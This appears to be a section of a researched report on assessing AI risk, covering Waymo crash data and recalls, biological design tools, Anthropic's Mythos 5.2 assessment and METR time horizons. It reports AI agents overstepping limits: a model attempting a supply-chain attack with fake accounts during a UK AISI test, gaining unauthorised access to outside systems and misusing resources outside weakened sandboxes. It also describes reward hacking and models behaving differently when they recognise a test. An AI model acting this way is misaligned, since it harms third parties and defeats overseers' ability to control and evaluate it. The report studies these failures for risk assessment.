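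Driverless taxis have shown the same pattern on real roads. In May 2026 Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. The recall followed one incident with an empty car. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. A fix can spread just as widely, and Waymo applied an interim remedy to every affected car on the day of the incident.

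### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. The newest version covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo takes its own crash data from federally required reports and the human crash data from police records in the same areas. It compares only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, leaving out freeways because it has driven too few miles on them.

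Two adjustments make the comparison fairer. Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. It also gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile.

Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death. Waymo had about 3, or 95% fewer. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% fewer, at about 183 instead of 1,024, and so were crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. The reduction in injury crashes varies by type:

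| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Lateral, between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
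| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Other | 20 | 3 | −85% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its share includes crashes in which another driver hit the back of its car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, agrees on the direction of the differences in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

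All the differences in the table are statistically significant. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a paper by Waymo's researchers on the first 56.7 million miles, gives a 96% reduction in intersection crashes with injuries, with a 95% confidence interval of 87–99%. For serious injuries over the full 271.3 million miles, a count of 3 against an expected 58 implies an interval of roughly 85–99%. The evidence from a single city can be much weaker. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in the Atlanta area, but human drivers would have had only about two over the 8.6 million miles it drove there. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have had about a one-in-seven chance of having none.

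An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, supports the main result. Using crash reports from 2021 to 2024, IIHS counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The smaller overall reduction suggests that Waymo's advantage is smaller in minor crashes.

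The institute was more critical of the federal data. Companies must report crashes but not miles, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors. A change in the reporting rules can also interrupt a series of figures. Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its total crashes, including minor ones, with those of human drivers because a reporting threshold introduced in June 2025 treats some types of minor crash differently from others, and no human figures follow the same rule.

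The most serious objection to Waymo's comparison concerns deaths. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, calls the claim that Waymo is already saving lives "hype", because deaths are so rare that proving an improvement takes an enormous number of miles. The US average is a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo agrees that it can't yet report a separate result for deaths. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that on a wide range of other measures the cars endanger people 80% to 90% less often. Deaths have probably fallen along with serious injuries on the same streets, but this has not yet been shown.

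Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes did. The human average also includes people in old cars with fewer safety features. But *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

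Waymo's safety record has two other gaps that are harder to close. Gizmodo notes that companies disclose little about how often remote staff help the cars, so the record reflects the combined performance of the software and its human helpers. Waymo also pools the results of every software version it has used. A good record over 271.3 million miles is therefore weaker evidence about the next update, which could introduce a new fault in every car at once.

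### Where the procedure breaks down

A test result applies only inside the operating domain. Waymo's figures come from urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), whereas about a quarter of human driving is on highways, according to Gizmodo. Waymo had a good record on city streets, but in June 2026 it recalled more than 3,800 cars after its vehicles drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026).

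The problem came back in the autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, counts at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo updated its software. A few days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that a second recall covered cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

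A limit on use works only if the system, or someone supervising it, can tell when conditions fall outside it. A freeway lane can be inside the operating domain in the afternoon and outside it that night, once a road crew has put out cones. As an interim remedy for flooding, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads where floods were likely, instead of relying on the cars to detect unsafe conditions. This makes the domain smaller and the service less useful, but it gives the assessor a boundary that the operator can enforce.

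A badly chosen objective is harder to detect, because the test normally measures success by the same objective. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues describe a well-known example in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). US hospitals used a program to choose patients for extra care, and its developers had trained it to predict each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. It predicted costs well, and testing it on more patients would only have confirmed this. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers found the fault by comparing the program's scores with how ill the patients were.

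A risk assessment can also turn out wrong because people trust the system too much. IIHS contrasts Waymo's cars with the partial automation in many private cars, which requires a driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. Many drivers trust the technology too much, and their attention fades because watching a machine that is nearly always right is monotonous. The invented insurer's reviewers could also become too trusting. If its assessment assumes that they catch 80% of the model's 1,000 errors, 200 get through. If they get used to agreeing with the model and catch only 20%, 800 of the same 1,000 errors get through.

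### Biological design tools

A "weak" system can be among the most dangerous. Biological design tools are AI models trained on data about proteins, genes or whole genomes. Some predict a protein's shape, and others propose new proteins or genetic sequences with properties a researcher wants. Scientists use them to develop medicines, vaccines and industrial enzymes. Many of these tools cannot do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter or booking a train, but some of the knowledge that helps a scientist disable a virus could also help someone make a virus more harmful.

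The classical procedure is poorly suited to this kind of risk. The claims model does harm when it makes an error, so improving its accuracy makes it safer, but a biological tool could do the most harm when it works exactly as its developers intended, for a user with bad intentions. The harm also has no obvious upper limit, because a contagious disease can spread far beyond where it started. Assessors have no record of past AI-assisted attacks to estimate a frequency from. If they guess that an attack killing ten million people has a one-in-a-million chance each year, the expected toll is ten deaths a year, but if the true chance is one in a thousand, the expected toll is ten thousand deaths a year.

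Assessments have therefore concentrated on what the tools can do. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that existing tools could help design relatively simple things such as toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch. Making anything from a design still took laboratory skill. About six months later, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025) that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which worked. These viruses do not infect people, and the developers of the underlying models had left out data on viruses that do. The result shows how quickly an assessment of these tools can become outdated, although it does not show that AI can design a human virus.

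Open access is a further concern. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, examined 57 leading tools and put 13 in its highest category of concern. Eight of these were fully open, so anyone could download them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards. Waymo owns all its cars and can restrict them within a day, but the developer of a downloaded tool cannot recall it, narrow its operating domain or see how people use it. Large AI companies set capability thresholds for their general models, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they must add safeguards or stop, but a university group releasing a specialised tool may have no such policy.

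Some of the most useful limits therefore apply to the steps after design. Many companies that sell custom DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues found that screening programs missed some AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. After software updates, the programs caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so the share that would have been harmful is uncertain. Screening also protects only against orders placed with companies that use it.

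## Assessing the risk of a general system

An assessor of the household-claims model could start from a short list of uses, because the insurer wanted the model for one job. The developer of a general model cannot write such a list, because customers decide what to do with the model after its release, and many build it into products the developer never sees. Every later step of the procedure relied on that list, so developers of general AI have adopted a different procedure that starts from the worst harms a model could cause.

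### Open-ended uses and hidden abilities

The same general model can screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft legal documents and write software. Wang and colleagues point out that each use has its own hazards. Screening can discriminate, a story can be unsuitable for children, a legal draft can contain invented facts, and code can have security flaws. An assessment broad enough to cover all four uses leaves out most of the detail that makes any one of them risky. Other companies can also fine-tune the model, or train it further, for purposes the developer may not know about.

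A general model is also harder to test. Evaluators could compare the claims model's decisions with known outcomes, but they mostly test general models on broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues call the link between those scores and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous". The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

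Checking a random sample of real requests would help, but it would still miss rare uses. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 requests and finds no harmful answers. The true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, since the upper 95% confidence limit after a clean sample is about three divided by the sample size. At 100 million requests a day, that would mean up to 30,000 harmful answers a day. A use that accounts for one request in a million would come up about 100 times a day, but the sample would have a 99% chance of missing it.

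Abilities are as hard to list as uses, because developers train a language model to predict text and find out afterwards what else it can do. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on one arithmetic test from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding the words "Let's think step by step" to the problems, without changing the model. An assessor who relied on the first score would have badly underrated the model, and any customer could have found the better method after release.

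Many abilities are useful to both honest and malicious users. Defenders and attackers, for example, both have to find a flaw in a program before they can repair or exploit it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in a test by the company. An engineer at Mozilla said that the model roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding flaws in the Firefox browser. Removing this ability would make the model less dangerous but also less useful to Mozilla. The risk therefore depends partly on who has access, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

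### An agent attacks a real software project

An agent's user sets a goal, and the agent works out the steps. This saves the user effort, but designers cannot check every possible set of steps in advance. Allianz's hypothetical portfolio program, which discovered that illegal activities were more profitable, was an early example. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a real case in its own tests.

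AISI was testing the hacking skills of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, a common exercise in computer security. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was deliberately enabled, as was then standard in AISI's tests of this kind, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval extends from about 11% to 35%.

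In the worst case, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated this behaviour by recreating the test in simulation. The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. When the researchers asked it directly, it often answered that an attack would harm real people, yet it frequently attacked in those same situations. An assessor therefore cannot rely on an agent's answers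 about right and wrong to predict what it will do. The paper found similar results in other companies' models, although the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

The 21% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because AISI had asked for hacking and the model ran without its normal safeguards. But the reliability of an operating domain depends on the people and software that enforce it, and agents have also reached real systems when nobody meant to give them internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each case the instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet.

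Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models recognising that they were being tested. The International AI Safety Report finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about a general model than about a claims model.

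### Faults that spread between products and agents

A fault in a widely used model can affect many products at once. If 50 companies each build their own claims model, and each model has a 2% chance of a serious fault in any year, then on average one company a year will have a fault. If all 50 buy the same general model instead, with the same 2% chance, the average is still one company a year, but all 50 are affected together about once every 50 years. The companies may not be able to repair the fault themselves, since only the developer controls the underlying model.

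Agents that work in a team might also pick up bad behaviour from one another. One example is reward hacking, or getting credit for a task by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the work. Suppose an agent working alone has a 2% chance of cheating like this. In a team of 100 agents that cheat independently, about two will do so.

Now suppose that five teammates see each cheat succeed, and each has a 40% chance of copying it. Every cheat then leads to two more on average, those two lead to four, and the cheating spreads until most of the team has seen it. An assessor who tested the agents one at a time would measure only the 2% and greatly underestimate the problem in the team.

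This matters when several agents share a complex transaction. In a warehouse purchase, one agent might mark a title check as complete without doing it. If a second agent then learns to skip its own checks, the two agents are no longer independent safeguards.

### How Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2

Developers of the most capable models now choose a few severe harms and ask whether a model could cause them. The International AI Safety Report counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework for doing this in 2025. Anthropic's November 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.2 is a detailed example. It builds on a company-wide risk report from August, so it concentrates on what the new model changes.

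The first step is a threat model, an account of who or what could cause a harm and how. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, AI that automates research, and misalignment, in which a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users. In an earlier report, from February, Anthropic explained that misalignment could become catastrophic if AI developers and governments came to rely on models to write large amounts of critical code, because a model could use that access to manipulate decisions or plant security flaws. The model might do this because it persistently pursued a dangerous goal, pursued one only in some situations, or made an innocent mistake when the stakes were high.

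Anthropic then sets capability thresholds. Its *System Card* (2026) for the preceding model, Mythos 5.1, describes two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The one-task procedure failed for biological tools because assessors had no past attacks from which to estimate a frequency. Thresholds like these avoid that problem because assessors can test whether a model has a certain ability without such data.

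The drawback of thresholds is that ability grows gradually, so a model just below CB-2 may be nearly as dangerous as one just above it. Since February 2026, Anthropic has put less emphasis on thresholds and more on judging overall risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of one of its earlier system cards.

The third step is evaluation. A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability or that the evaluators failed to bring it out, as Kojima's arithmetic example showed. Evaluators therefore try to get the model's best performance, for example by testing a version without safeguards, giving it good tools or pairing it with experts. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the set-up can affect a score.

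Anthropic gave experts 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on one of two demanding research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at searching the literature and analysing data, and poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

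Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what score would have changed the decision. The criticism is fair, because a developer has a lot of discretion when it defines a threshold in words and decides after seeing the results whether a model has crossed it, even if it acts in good faith.

A different test looks for misalignment. Companies often run agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer system from which an agent can open only certain files, programs and connections. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a set of deliberately weakened sandboxes. In each one, the agent gets a routine task, and something outside the sandbox, such as a file or a password, would help it finish. The agent is never asked or authorised to leave. The test runs inside a second, stronger sandbox, so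 the agent cannot reach anything real.

The test covers more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews. The results distinguish between trying to reach outside, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. Mythos 5 did the last of these in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, while Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models did so in 0.6–1.6%. These newer models still reached or tried to reach outside in 21–32% of scenarios, so their low rate of misuse does not mean they stay inside.

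Every scenario contains a temptation, so these percentages are not the chance of an escape in normal use. To estimate that chance, a company would also need to know how often its agents encounter one. Suppose it gives them a million tasks a month and one task in a thousand offers a similar temptation. Agents would misuse something outside the sandbox 258 times a month at the rate for Mythos 5, and between 6 and 16 times at the rates for the newer models. The company can reduce the number by fixing its sandboxes, whichever model it uses.

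Anthropic ran most of these tests itself, so outside evaluation is important. METR (2026) examined the model's ability to do AI research under an unpaid agreement, with access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It found that the model was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results can be checked, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary is therefore less independent than an aircraft inspector's report, but more independent than a company's description of its own product.

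### Safeguards, remaining risk and monitoring

Once testers have found a dangerous ability, the developer has to limit who can use it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how Anthropic released its new model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions. When Fable's filters block a request, an older model answers instead.

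When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 100 of every 10 million biology questions come from people who want to cause harm, a filter that catches 99% of those questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will stop 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Vetting users makes the filter less of a burden on researchers. Pogorelec writes that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic considers its safeguards just as strong. The drop in blocks alone cannot confirm this, because it could mean either that the filter raised fewer false alarms or that it missed more harmful requests.

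Some safeguards for agents are simple. Anthropic tried telling models what kind of sandbox they were in, what they could not access, and that they should stop and report when they lacked permission. According to 杨, these instructions cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68–96%. When Anthropic added a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox and an automatic check on each action, unjustified use of outside resources fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. The company warns that these measures do not replace a properly built sandbox.

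The next step is to judge how much risk remains. Anthropic's August report supports its conclusion on misalignment with eight claims. Some are about the models, for instance that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others are about the company's defences, which it considers "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe even if that claim is wrong. Suppose there is a 2% chance of hidden misalignment and a 70% chance that the defences would work. The remaining risk is then 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.6%. This assumes that the defences work equally well against faults that testing missed, but they may not, because whatever hid a fault from the testers could also hide it from the people monitoring the model.

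Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 as low. Earlier in the year it had called the risk from its models "very low", but it raised the rating in August because the incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Mowshowitz tentatively accepts the new rating but complains that such judgements are ultimately "a function of vibes". In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how much to discount the good results.

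Outsiders have also questioned Anthropic's reasoning about AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 sets the threshold at a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Mowshowitz disputes the decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the corresponding threshold, since METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. Because that estimate is uncertain and close to the threshold, the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof.

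Monitoring continues after release because customers will find uses and abilities that the testers did not, but it can also fail. Anthropic discovered that one of its filters had a gap for eleven months, and it revised an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document. The company's first search for test incidents, through about 141,000 transcripts, also missed one of the four. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The wider search found no further cases as serious. Staff could recheck a useful share of the claims model's decisions by hand, but with this many transcripts, people depend on one AI system to check another.

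### The case for assessing deployment instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think this approach puts too much weight on the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which changed the economy over decades as factories and households learned to use it. They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it to affect the world. They argue that risk depends mainly on how people deploy a system and what control they keep, so developers cannot make a model safe in isolation.

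Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model writing a persuasive email cannot determine whether the sender will use it for marketing or for fraud, because the words may be the same. The email provider, however, can see that the sender has contacted thousands of strangers, and the recipient's browser can warn about a false website. They therefore want most defences against misuse placed in services like these. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that regulations for a model as a whole tend to be broad but shallow, because the risks arise in particular uses.

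Their argument about misalignment relies on the claim that a system will have to perform reliably in less important decisions long before an organisation lets it make important ones. Organisations can also use methods that work for other dangerous technologies, such as audits, restricted access and automatic shut-offs, so people can remain in control without approving every action.

The 2026 incidents support much of this. Without an internet connection, Mythos 5 could not have attacked a real software project, and a few lines of instructions greatly reduced escapes from the weakened sandboxes. A company that lets an agent prepare a warehouse purchase but requires a person to approve the payment has removed a large part of the risk without changing the model.

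But the same incidents show how easily control fails. AISI, whose job includes testing dangerous systems, left internet access on, and the evaluations behind the other four incidents were online by mistake. An ordinary business is unlikely to be more careful. A business also cannot decide how strong a sandbox needs to be, or how closely to watch an agent, without knowing what the model can do. Good control of deployment therefore depends on the capability tests that Narayanan and Kapoor want to rely on less.

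A further weakness of gradual trust is that it assumes good conduct in small matters predicts good conduct in large ones. This is reasonable for a claims model that makes the same kind of decision every day, but an agent that has booked a thousand business trips without trouble has not yet faced a seller who offers it a profitable way to break the rules. Gradual adoption also does not protect against someone who uses a model to help make a biological weapon, since one user with access is enough. Defences outside the model, such as screening DNA orders, help but have gaps.

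Whether the developer's or the business's risk assessment matters more depends on the harm. The business using the model is better placed to assess the risk of an invented fact in a legal draft or a mistaken payment, because it knows what is at stake and can check the work. But if a customer asks about a weapon that could kill people far away, there may be nobody downstream who can intervene, so the developer has to know what the model can do before releasing it.

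## How long a task AI can finish, and how reliably

An agent that buys a warehouse or breaks into a company's network has to get many steps right in a row. One mistake can spoil all the work before it, so an agent can be very reliable at single steps and still fail at most long tasks.

### Why long tasks are hard

Suppose a task has 100 steps, an AI agent succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and any failure ruins the whole task. If the failures are independent, the agent finishes the task 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time.

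An agent that notices its own mistakes can get the same improvement without making fewer of them. If it makes an error in 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and its success rate is back at 90%. This works well in programming, because a faulty program often fails a test at once and the agent can edit it and try again.

In a complex transaction, nobody can repair a mistake made at certain steps, such as signing a contract or sending a payment. If 5 of the 100 steps are like this, the chance of success falls from 90% to 86%. Those 5 steps cause about a third of the remaining failures, so they are the best places for a person to check the agent's work.

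The calculation also assumes that a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this with two open reasoning models on a task whose steps could be checked one by one. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which both versions shared. The largest cause seemed to be the longer lists the models had to read. Measuring reliability on short pieces of work and multiplying the results may therefore overestimate how often an agent will finish the whole job.

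### How METR measures a time horizon

People can divide the same task into different numbers of steps, so METR instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability.

METR starts with a set of tasks that a program can score. The version it used until this autumn had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them with the same instructions as the AI, typically making about four attempts per task. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one attempt succeeds in one hour and another in four, the human time is two hours.

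An AI agent then makes six separate attempts at each task. Reviewers look for reward hacking and rescore runs in which the agent cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time. It can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which (t/h)^β equals 1/4, so it equals h divided by 4^(1/β). With a 50% horizon of 40 hours and β equal to 1, the 80% horizon would be 10 hours.

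A 40-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 40 hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones would understand.

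### From even odds to dependable work

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time explained METR's early data well. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

An agent with a half-life of 40 hours would succeed 80% of the time on 13-hour tasks and 99% of the time on 35-minute tasks.

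Kwa and colleagues at METR found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, whereas Ord's curve makes them almost a third as long. At METR's ratio, the agent with a 40-hour 50% horizon would reach 80% success only on tasks of up to 8 hours.

Ord has since stopped assuming a constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) fitted the data with a Weibull curve, which puts an exponent k on t/h in Ord's formula so that the failure rate can rise or fall during a task. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Ord accepts the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6. The table shows what each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The logistic row uses METR's fivefold gap.

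| Curve | 10% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 133 hours | 13 hours | 35 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 296 hours | 6 hours | 2 minutes |
| Logistic | 513 hours | 8 hours | 12 minutes |

The curves agree fairly well at 80% but differ widely at 99%. Ord reports an even wider gap in Hamilton's fits, where the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve. The logistic curve fits slightly better overall, but Hamilton objects that it creates an "illusion of perfection" on short tasks, where even the best systems make some random errors. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

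METR does not publish estimates of how long a task AI can finish at very high reliability, such as 99%. It would need many more very short tasks to make them, and a few broken tasks could skew the result. If the scoring program wrongly rejected correct work on 1 task in 100, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

Zhao shows that a k below 1 doesn't establish that agents become safer as they work through a task. If half of all tasks were easy, with a 1% chance of failure per hour, and half were hard, with a 50% chance, an agent would succeed on about 75% of one-hour tasks. It would succeed on 45% of ten-hour tasks, nearly all of them easy, compared with only 5% if every task carried the average risk. The hourly failure rate would seem to fall as tasks got longer, even though it stayed constant within each task. A business therefore has no reason to relax its checks halfway through a long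 job.

### METR's November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models. Only 31 of the 228 took a person eight hours or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to what the model could do.

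On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures are 50% horizons, so "can finish" should be read as roughly even odds of success.

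| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The older rows no longer describe current systems, and the last row comes from a different set of tasks. The first four rows are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which also gives doubling times of about seven months for 2019–2025, 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024. The new doubling time lies between the last two, so it shows that growth is still fast but not that it has sped up again. At this rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so a risk assessment based on last year's models would be badly out of date.

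### Work that needs judgement

Models did much worse on the new open-ended tasks. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

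Training explains part of the difference. Companies improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the training process strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. As the ARC Prize Foundation argued, this favours fields where a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to learn whether the choice was right, and experts may disagree even then.

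METR had seen signs of the same weakness in June. Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model had solved, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. The improvement METR later found in Mythos 5.2 was on checkable work, such as a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, where contestants can tell whether an idea worked by timing the run.

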